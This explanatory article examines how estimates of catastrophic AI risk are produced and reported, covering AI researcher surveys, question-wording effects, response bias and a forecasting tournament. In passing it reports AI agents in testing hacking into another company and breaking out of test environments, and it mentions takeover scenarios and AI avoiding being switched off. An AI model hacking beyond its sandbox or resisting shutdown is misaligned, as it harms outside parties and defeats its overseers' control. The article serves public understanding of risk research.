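# Expert surveys and formal models of catastrophic AI risk, and their use in policy

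## What the estimates are about and where the numbers come from

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are probabilities that artificial intelligence will cause harm ranging from thousands of deaths to human extinction, usually within a stated number of years. Individual researchers give them in interviews and posts, survey teams collect them by questionnaire, and analysts calculate them from explicit models of how AI could cause such harm. The common shorthand is p(doom), which *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so every estimate depends at least partly on human judgement.

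These figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at ">10% within the next decade", in a post quoted by CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he agreed. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's account of the interview, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*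 He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

Both statements are weaker than the headlines about them suggest. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, which both 11% and 60% would satisfy. He was speaking for himself, as Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and Anthropic has not adopted the figure. MyJoyOnline reported that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. He also said that present chatbots pose little risk of extinction. According to International Business Times, in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that arises when AI systems improve themselves. On that occasion, Hinton declined to call someone else's number unreasonable but did not give his own.

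### What kind of number this is

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 100% for how strongly someone believes an event will happen. Two careful people with the same evidence can hold different subjective probabilities, but each person's must still follow certain rules. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%, and a broad event must be at least as probable as any narrower event inside it. If someone gives many such numbers, other people can also check whether the things she put at 10% happen about one time in ten, though nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way.

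Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In October he told the Guardian, according to the Common Dreams report *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, that he gives his own estimates anyway to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison makes the stakes vivid but is slightly misleading, because bus operators have records of journeys and crashes, and a passenger who hears "10%" will assume the figure is based on those records.

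Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has criticized Hinton's figure on these grounds. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling it "not grounded on science". He is right if "science" means a count of cases or a method that has passed tests on similar questions. But the objection applies equally to low estimates. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Huang has insisted there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030. That is also a subjective probability, and no count supports it either. Hinton has a similar problem. If nobody can give a sensible estimate, he needs a reason beyond ignorance to call 1% foolish. His reason is that humanity has never before made beings that may soon be smarter than itself. Much of the two men's disagreement is about how much weight that reason deserves.

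### Why nobody can count past cases

For most risks, people start with a frequency, such as the number of crashes per flight. That method doesn't work for extinction by AI, because there haven't been many trials, past events don't resemble it, and no one would be left to record the result.

Humanity's survival since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 provides almost no evidence about the yearly risk of extinction from AI. Counting each year since then as one trial, and rounding up, gives four trials without an extinction. If the yearly risk were *p*, the chance of four such years in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above roughly 53%. By the usual 95% standard, the record is therefore compatible with any yearly risk between zero and about 53%. The calculation also treats the years as alike, while Hubinger's claim is about systems that do not exist yet.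 And anyone counting human extinctions will find zero, however high the risk was, because an extinction would leave nobody to count it.

There are records of smaller events. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI hacked into another company, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. With enough incidents of that sort, an analyst could estimate how often AI agents break out of their test environments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the steps between such a failure and extinction: the failure has real effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or recovery fails as well. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, so an analyst could learn a good deal about the early steps from a thousand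 break-outs but very little about the last ones.

### Guesses, surveys and models

Without a frequency to start from, people have produced numbers in three ways.

The simplest method is for one person to state a guess, as Hubinger did. The number alone doesn't show how the person reached it. A figure of 10% may come from months of thought about a particular scenario, or it may be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", as Axios put it in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

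A survey or standing panel asks many people the same question in the same words and reports how their answers vary. Readers can then see whether an outspoken researcher's view is typical of the field or an outlier. The answers are still guesses rather than measurements. If the respondents have all read the same arguments and share the same blind spot, surveying more of them makes the result more stable but not more accurate.

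A calculated model, or formal risk model, breaks an outcome into events and quantities, estimates each one, and calculates the result from them. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they do. The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%. This is the same figure as the guess, but a critic can now say which step is wrong and see how much it matters. Where data are missing, however, the inputs are themselves somebody's subjective probabilities. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki, who decline to give any probability of extinction, warn that a single multiplication of factors hides the differences between routes. Misuse of an obedient AI system, for example, involves no loss of control.

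### Which outcome the number is for

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Scribner observes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The later sections distinguish five outcomes. Each invented case in the right-hand column shows how one outcome differs from those next to it.

| Outcome | What counts | A case that separates it |
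|---|---|---|
| Literal extinction | Every human being is dead | A sect uses an AI model to design a virus, and the virus kills everyone. No AI system ever held power. |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity | More than 800 million deaths at today's population | A war with autonomous weapons kills a billion people. The rest rebuild and go on governing themselves. |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity loses control over its own future for good, whether or not people survive | Over decades, institutions hand their decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back. People live long and comfortable lives. |
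| AI takeover | AI systems gain so much power, against people's will, that people cannot stop them | AI systems seize control of several states, and people win it back after six years. The disempowerment was real but not permanent. |
| Smaller harm event | Harm above a much lower threshold, for instance 1,000 deaths or a billion dollars of damage | An attacker uses AI to shut down hospital computers and 2,000 patients die. The country otherwise carries on. |

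"Catastrophe" can refer to any row of this table, so it means little without a threshold. Even the 10% threshold is very high by historical standards, since the Second World War, on common estimates, killed about 3% of the people then alive. But it is still far short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why people scattered across the planet, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. Someone can therefore consistently think that a billion deaths are fairly likely and that extinction is very unlikely.

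Extinction is one of the ways in which more than 10% of humanity can die, so it cannot be more probable than that outcome over the same period. Nor can it be more probable than permanent disempowerment as the table defines it, since an extinct humanity has no control over anything. A respondent who gives 5% to extinction and 3% to the death of more than a tenth of humanity has made a mistake, one of the few in the field that anyone can detect before the outcome is known. Takeover and mass death overlap, but neither contains the other, so a respondent can consistently rate either as more probable.

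People easily confuse these outcomes in public debate. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote in a post that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios carried the post alongside Hubinger's in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The phrase in brackets could cover many outcomes other than extinction. International Business Times went further, comparing Hubinger's figure with the range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for a civilisational catastrophe, and describing them as different numbers on the same claim. The claims are different, so it makes no sense to rank the two men by these numbers.

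### Conditions and time horizons

A conditional probability is the probability of an event if something else is true. It is written P(*A* | *B*) and read as "the probability of *A* given *B*". The later steps of the toy model were conditional, such as the 40% chance of losing control *given* that someone builds superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, made a conditional claim without numbers. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens "then most people could die". Axios printed this in a story about the odds of extinction, but Christiano did not say how likely anyone is to build such a system, he distinguished losing control from dying, and he referred to most people rather than everyone.

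To get from a conditional figure to an overall one, a forecaster needs the probability of the condition as well. With *E* for extinction within ten years and *S* for the arrival of superintelligence in that time:

P(*E*) = P(*E* | *S*) × P(*S*) + P(*E* | not *S*) × P(not *S*)

Researchers who agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be can still give very different estimates of overall extinction risk if they disagree about how likely it is to arrive within the period. For example, two researchers might both think that superintelligence would bring a 20% chance of extinction within the period and that the risk without it is negligible. If one gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving in time and the other 25%, their overall estimates are 16% and 5%. A newspaper that reported only those estimates would make the first researcher look about three times as worried about the technology.

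Some estimates depend on conditions that are easy to miss. Scribner reproduces a chart from a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% under "the current business path", meaning that companies carry on as they are. A respondent who expects governments to step in could give 21.5% here and a lower figure for what she thinks will happen. Readers also can't tell from the label "catastrophic harm" how many deaths or how much damage would qualify.

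Each estimate also needs a time horizon, the period within which the event has to happen. Hubinger's was ten years. Hinton's well-known 10% to 20% was for thirty, according to Fortune (2026). At a constant yearly rate, 10% over ten years becomes about 27% over thirty, so the same percentage over different periods implies quite different levels of risk. The horizon can change when an estimate is reported. The Los Angeles Times article correctly gives Hubinger's as "within the next decade", but its opening summary uses "this decade", which shortens ten years to about four.

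### One figure from many answers

The single number a survey reports for a group is normally the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the last expert changes her answer to 12%, the mean drops to 6% but the median stays at 5%.

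Answers about AI catastrophe are often lopsided like this, with many low figures and a few very high ones, so the choice between median and mean can change the headline figure severalfold. Neither is correct in general. The median does not reflect how high the highest answers are, even if those answers are right. A single answer near 100% can raise the mean well above the near-zero answers that many others gave. A median of 5% means that half of the experts gave 5% or less and half gave 5% or more, but readers regularly take it to mean that 5% of experts expect extinction.

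How the organisers obtained the answers also matters. In an opinion survey, experts fill in a questionnaire once and alone, with no training in probability and no discussion. An expert on computer vision may never have thought about extinction before and may spend only a minute on the question. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities and the uncertainty around them. Typically the organisers send every participant the same evidence, and a facilitator makes sure they all understand the question the same way. The participants give a range as well as a best guess, see one another's reasons, and then answer again. This takes days of each expert's time, so the groups tend to be small, whereas a questionnaire can reach thousands of people. The final answers are still subjective probabilities, but the experts have had to defend them to others.

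## Large surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running questionnaire about the future of AI. Katja Grace and her research project AI Impacts have run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and many public claims about what AI researchers think of extinction come from it. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites it for a median view of "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The 10% figure does come from the latest survey, but the researchers were answering a broader question than whether AI will kill everyone.

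### Who gets the questionnaire

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. A doctoral student with one paper on image recognition therefore qualifies, but a senior researcher at a company that has stopped publishing does not. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey was sent to 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and that 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey covered six venues and received answers from 2,778 people, 15% of those reached.

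The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains that she left out risk so that researchers worried about it would have no special reason to reply. She also offered participants about $50 each and sent many reminders. Before launch, trial respondents thought aloud as they answered, which showed the team where people misread questions.

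Each respondent sees only a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire, and most questions are shown to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, for example, only 655 people answered one of the extinction questions because the other 2,000 had received a different version, not because they skipped it. Random assignment also makes the survey an experiment. The groups that receive different wordings differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

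For questions about timing, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and publish the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement, so two analysts could get different dates from the same answers. For questions about risk, respondents type a percentage, and AI Impacts reports the mean, the median and the share of people who gave at least 10%.

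### Three wordings of the extinction question

Since 2023, AI Impacts has used three versions of its main risk question and given each respondent only one. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

| Version | Cause and time limit in the question | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean |
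|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances", no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The loss-of-control version covers fewer cases than the general one, which also includes extinction caused by people misusing an obedient AI system. The loss-of-control figure should therefore be lower, but it is higher. The same thing happened in 2022, when the means were 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the general version. With groups as large as those of 2023, chance would produce a gap of three points less than one time in a hundred. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the group results are inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause brings to mind a particular story,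 which feels more likely than the bare phrase "AI advances".

Another question, which all respondents receive, produces even lower estimates. Respondents are asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity. In 2023, "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This mean is just over half the 16.2% for the general wording, although the category is at least as broad and the question assumes that very powerful AI will arrive. The gap probably arises because people assign less to any one outcome when they must divide 100% among several than when they are asked about that outcome alone. Both figures could be right only if much of the danger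 came from weaker AI or from a world in which HLMI never arrives, which few people on either side of the debate believe.

The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean on the general wording rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences, whose median for a similar outcome was 2%, compared with the 5% that AI Impacts found in both 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes this discrepancy and that the two questions were not identical.

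Scher's summary is too strong because the main risk question combines literal extinction with permanent disempowerment, and the answers do not show how respondents divided their probability between them. Grace concedes this in AI Impacts' FAQ. She adds that some evidence suggests the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often tell her that other outcomes worry them more. The median for "kills us all" may therefore be well under 10%. Scher also added "if we keep building it", which is not in the question. Journalists had also reduced the question to extinction in January 2024, when many headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

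### From 5% to 10%

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports AI Impacts' latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the fullest press account. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general wording, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three wordings, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%, with 51% of these respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

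A survey's median can double in fourteen months even if few respondents change their minds, because people asked for a percentage tend to pick round numbers, and the median can jump from one popular answer to the next. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 53 answer 5% or less and 47 answer 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If four people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the other 96 have not changed their answers.

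The published figures fit this explanation fairly well. In 2023 the median for each of the three wordings was exactly 5% or exactly 10%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% depending on the wording. Those shares and the group sizes imply that between 44% and 48% of all respondents gave at least 10% that year. In 2024 the share was 51%, a rise of three to seven percentage points, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean over all three wordings rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. If the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023, chance alone would produce a rise of that size only about one time in thirty.

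Concern therefore seems to have grown among the people who replied, but by much less than the doubled median suggests. Some of the rise may also come from a change in who replied, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys. The new median of 10% also matches the median that the loss-of-control wording had already produced in 2022 and 2023.

### All tasks or all occupations

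The largest wording effect in the series is on forecast dates. Some respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, meaning that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others estimate when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Respondents have always put the automation of all occupations decades later, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

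| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks by | 50% chance of all occupations by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations get different answers, but they suggest several explanations. Only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who get the occupation question first consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may well lead them to choose later dates than they would for "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also think of robots when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or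 they may estimate when employers will actually replace people, although the instructions ask only about feasibility.

A subtler change of format also moves the dates. Half of the respondents get a probability and supply a year ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half get a year and supply a probability. In 2023 the first format put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. When a news report says that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042, that date is therefore an average of two quite different answers. It also comes from only one of two questions, and the other yields 2098.

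Question wording can shift a forecast date by half a century, and it could also shift estimates of the probability of extinction. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group gave a percentage. The other first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

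Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer "5%" really mean something tiny. She argues that a person who thinks the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and has no reason to type 5. This is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but a weaker one to the possibility that people have no settled probability and construct one from whatever the question presents. Her better evidence against that possibility is that respondents who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. If comparison with other rare events reliably shrank the estimate, the people who had thought longest should already have met such comparisons and lowered their figures. The experiment used members of the public, and running it on AI researchers would resolve much of the uncertainty.

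### People who never started

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected to the framing of the whole survey because he thinks many of its questions are written from the standpoint of people who already worry about existential risk. The question about long-run impact does require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which some researchers doubt. If the questions irritate sceptics, some may give up, and the remaining answers would then overstate how worried the field is.

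Grace replies that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example. She adds that very few people gave up. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. She also calculates that the median would still be 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question belonged to the least worried part of the sample.

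The 95% completion rate shows that few respondents left halfway, but the framing could still have influenced those who finished. The rate also covers only people who answered at least one question. AI Impacts counted 18,459 working addresses in 2023, so more than 15,600 researchers answered nothing. Any sceptics who recognised the organisers' names, guessed the topic and deleted the email would be among them.

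Grace's evidence about this larger group is indirect. The invitation does not mention risk, so most people cannot have decided whether to take part on that basis. About 15% of those who open the survey and look at questions leave without answering, but they can see at most three pages, and extinction appears only on the third. When she varied the logos on the 2022 invitation, response rates hardly changed, which suggests that the organisers' reputation attracts or repels few people. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most demographic groups replied at similar rates, but women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often but gave higher risk figures, so a sample that included their full share might have been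 slightly more worried.

Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire out of concern about it, so a higher response rate among worried researchers cannot explain the 5%.

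Some researchers may also refuse to take part because they find the subject silly or the exercise harmful. In 2024 AI Impacts offered a link where people who declined its survey could explain why. Of the tens of thousands of people contacted, twelve used the link, and two of them cited consequences they expected such research to have. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how common these motives are.

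Response bias could more easily change the 2024 median of 10% than the 2023 median of 5% that Grace defended. Across the three wordings, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%. If about two in every hundred respondents took part because they were worried, and would otherwise have stayed away, the true median is below 10%. That is a small bias for a survey to which nine in ten people did not respond. In 2023, 10% of respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so the sample included enough people who might have taken part for that reason. The results support the statement that about half of those who replied gave 10% or more, but the claim that the median AI researcher thinks 10% also depends on the views of those who did not reply.

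According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team thinks the sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues whose authors are invited. The survey can therefore show that some published academics share Hubinger's worry, but it is a poor guide to how common the worry is among his colleagues.

Some experts would rather not give a number. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a further group said far too little is known to estimate it. A large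 survey that accepts only percentages cannot record that last view, so people who hold it will either be missing from the results or have entered a figure in which they have little confidence.

### Familiarity with the arguments

*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts which AI safety concepts they knew and how they reacted to the field's arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

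This has two possible explanations, which a single questionnaire cannot distinguish. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, in which case the field's median is too low because most of the field has not learned them. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to seek out the arguments. Even the first explanation would not prove the arguments sound, since bad arguments can also persuade people. In AI Impacts' data, the difference is small. Respondents who had barely considered the subject had the same 5% median as everyone else, so unfamiliarity cannot explain much of the disagreement there.

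### Views on slowing down

Researchers who give a high estimate of AI risk do not necessarily favour slowing AI progress. AI Impacts also asks what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment and only 34% wanted a slower pace, at least a sixth of respondents gave a risk that high but did not prefer to slow down. Some of them may think that faster progress would cure diseases or prevent other disasters, and some may doubt that a slower pace would make AI safer. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% in favour of giving AI safety a higher priority.

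Most respondents also don't worry about extinction from day to day. In the same survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI systems with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open-ended question. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still name deepfakes first, because people asked for their "main concern" tend to think about what they see happening now.

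Two years later researchers appeared to want more restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is probably the survey that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the Cybernews survey had 103 respondents, almost 40% of whom wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. If both reports describe the same survey, at least another tenth must have wanted to stop development altogether.

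Comparing the Cybernews result with AI Impacts' 34% can't establish that researchers changed their minds, although they had reasons to. In July 2026 AI agents broke into a company, and in September the heads of two leading laboratories called for a slower pace. With 103 respondents, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even if they are a fair sample of the field. Cybernews also accepted people who had only contributed to papers or posted preprints, and it asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asks which overall pace would make people feel optimistic.

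Almost half of the survey's respondents (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. When asked whether an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called this very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Those answers cannot be compared with the percentages from AI Impacts, because one researcher may call a 5% chance "very plausible" and another may use the phrase only for chances above 50%.

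## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

Forecasting tournaments and standing panels try to fix problems with questionnaires like AI Impacts', which record researchers' percentages but not their reasons, don't reward accuracy, and sample different people each time. Participants in tournaments and panels explain their forecasts in writing. In a tournament, they also argue with people who disagree and compete for prizes. A standing panel questions largely the same people repeatedly.

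Most such work on AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He pioneered the study of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Their records come mainly from questions about politics and economics over a year or two, so it is unclear how far their skill extends to forecasts about AI in 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

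The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other sources of risk. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the sizes as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she also counts answers about AI from 88 superforecasters.) Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions.

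Over the tournament's four stages, participants discussed their forecasts in teams and revised both the numbers and the written reasons. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change people's views "in the right direction", so persuasiveness alone was not supposed to win a prize.

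For the questions on AI, a catastrophe meant that AI caused more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. Extinction meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
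| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. But only about 30 people answered as AI experts, and they were not a random sample of the field. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The table is therefore weak evidence about what AI researchers in general believe.

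The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain little of the gap. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. The superforecasters who answered had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225% without that assumption, so Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples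 their estimate. However, the later question was not limited to extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%. Much of the increase may therefore come from the change of question.

The teams' summaries suggest that the groups disagreed more about how AI could kill everyone. Doubters argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt down millions of people in remote places. That last argument matters a great deal because the threshold for extinction was 5,000 survivors. Others replied that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technology nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

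The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were seeking support for what they already believed. Someone forecasting the distant future is unlikely to be embarrassed by a correction, so she has less reason to give up a favourite view. To support this explanation, the researchers note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the short term. But people could also make such forecasts because they consistently believe that AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability, and so expect the next few years to look fairly normal.

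The format may also have made it harder for participants to persuade each other. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week. By then the participant had forgotten nearly everything except their own notes. Another had wanted to set up calls because they had never seen people change each other's minds in a written comment thread.

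### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Tournament organisers normally reward accuracy once the outcome is known. A forecast about 2100 would take most of a lifetime to score, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

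For questions beyond 2030, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. An AI expert might enter 12% as her own view, 10% as her guess at the experts' median and 2% as her guess at the superforecasters'. Her score depended on how close the two guesses were to the real medians. The hope is that someone who can predict what careful people will conclude has understood the evidence and arguments as well as they have. But the score does not depend directly on her own forecast, the 12%, which is the number readers care about.

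Participants who scored high on predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The lower estimates deserve more weight if this skill goes with accuracy about the distant future. Hadshar mentions some evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts, but nobody has tested it over decades.

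Another explanation for the pattern is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' forecasts. In a tournament where most forecasts were low, this tendency lowers the scores of worried participants and raises those of unworried ones, regardless of who is right about AI. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have long discussed forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

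### The roots of the disagreement

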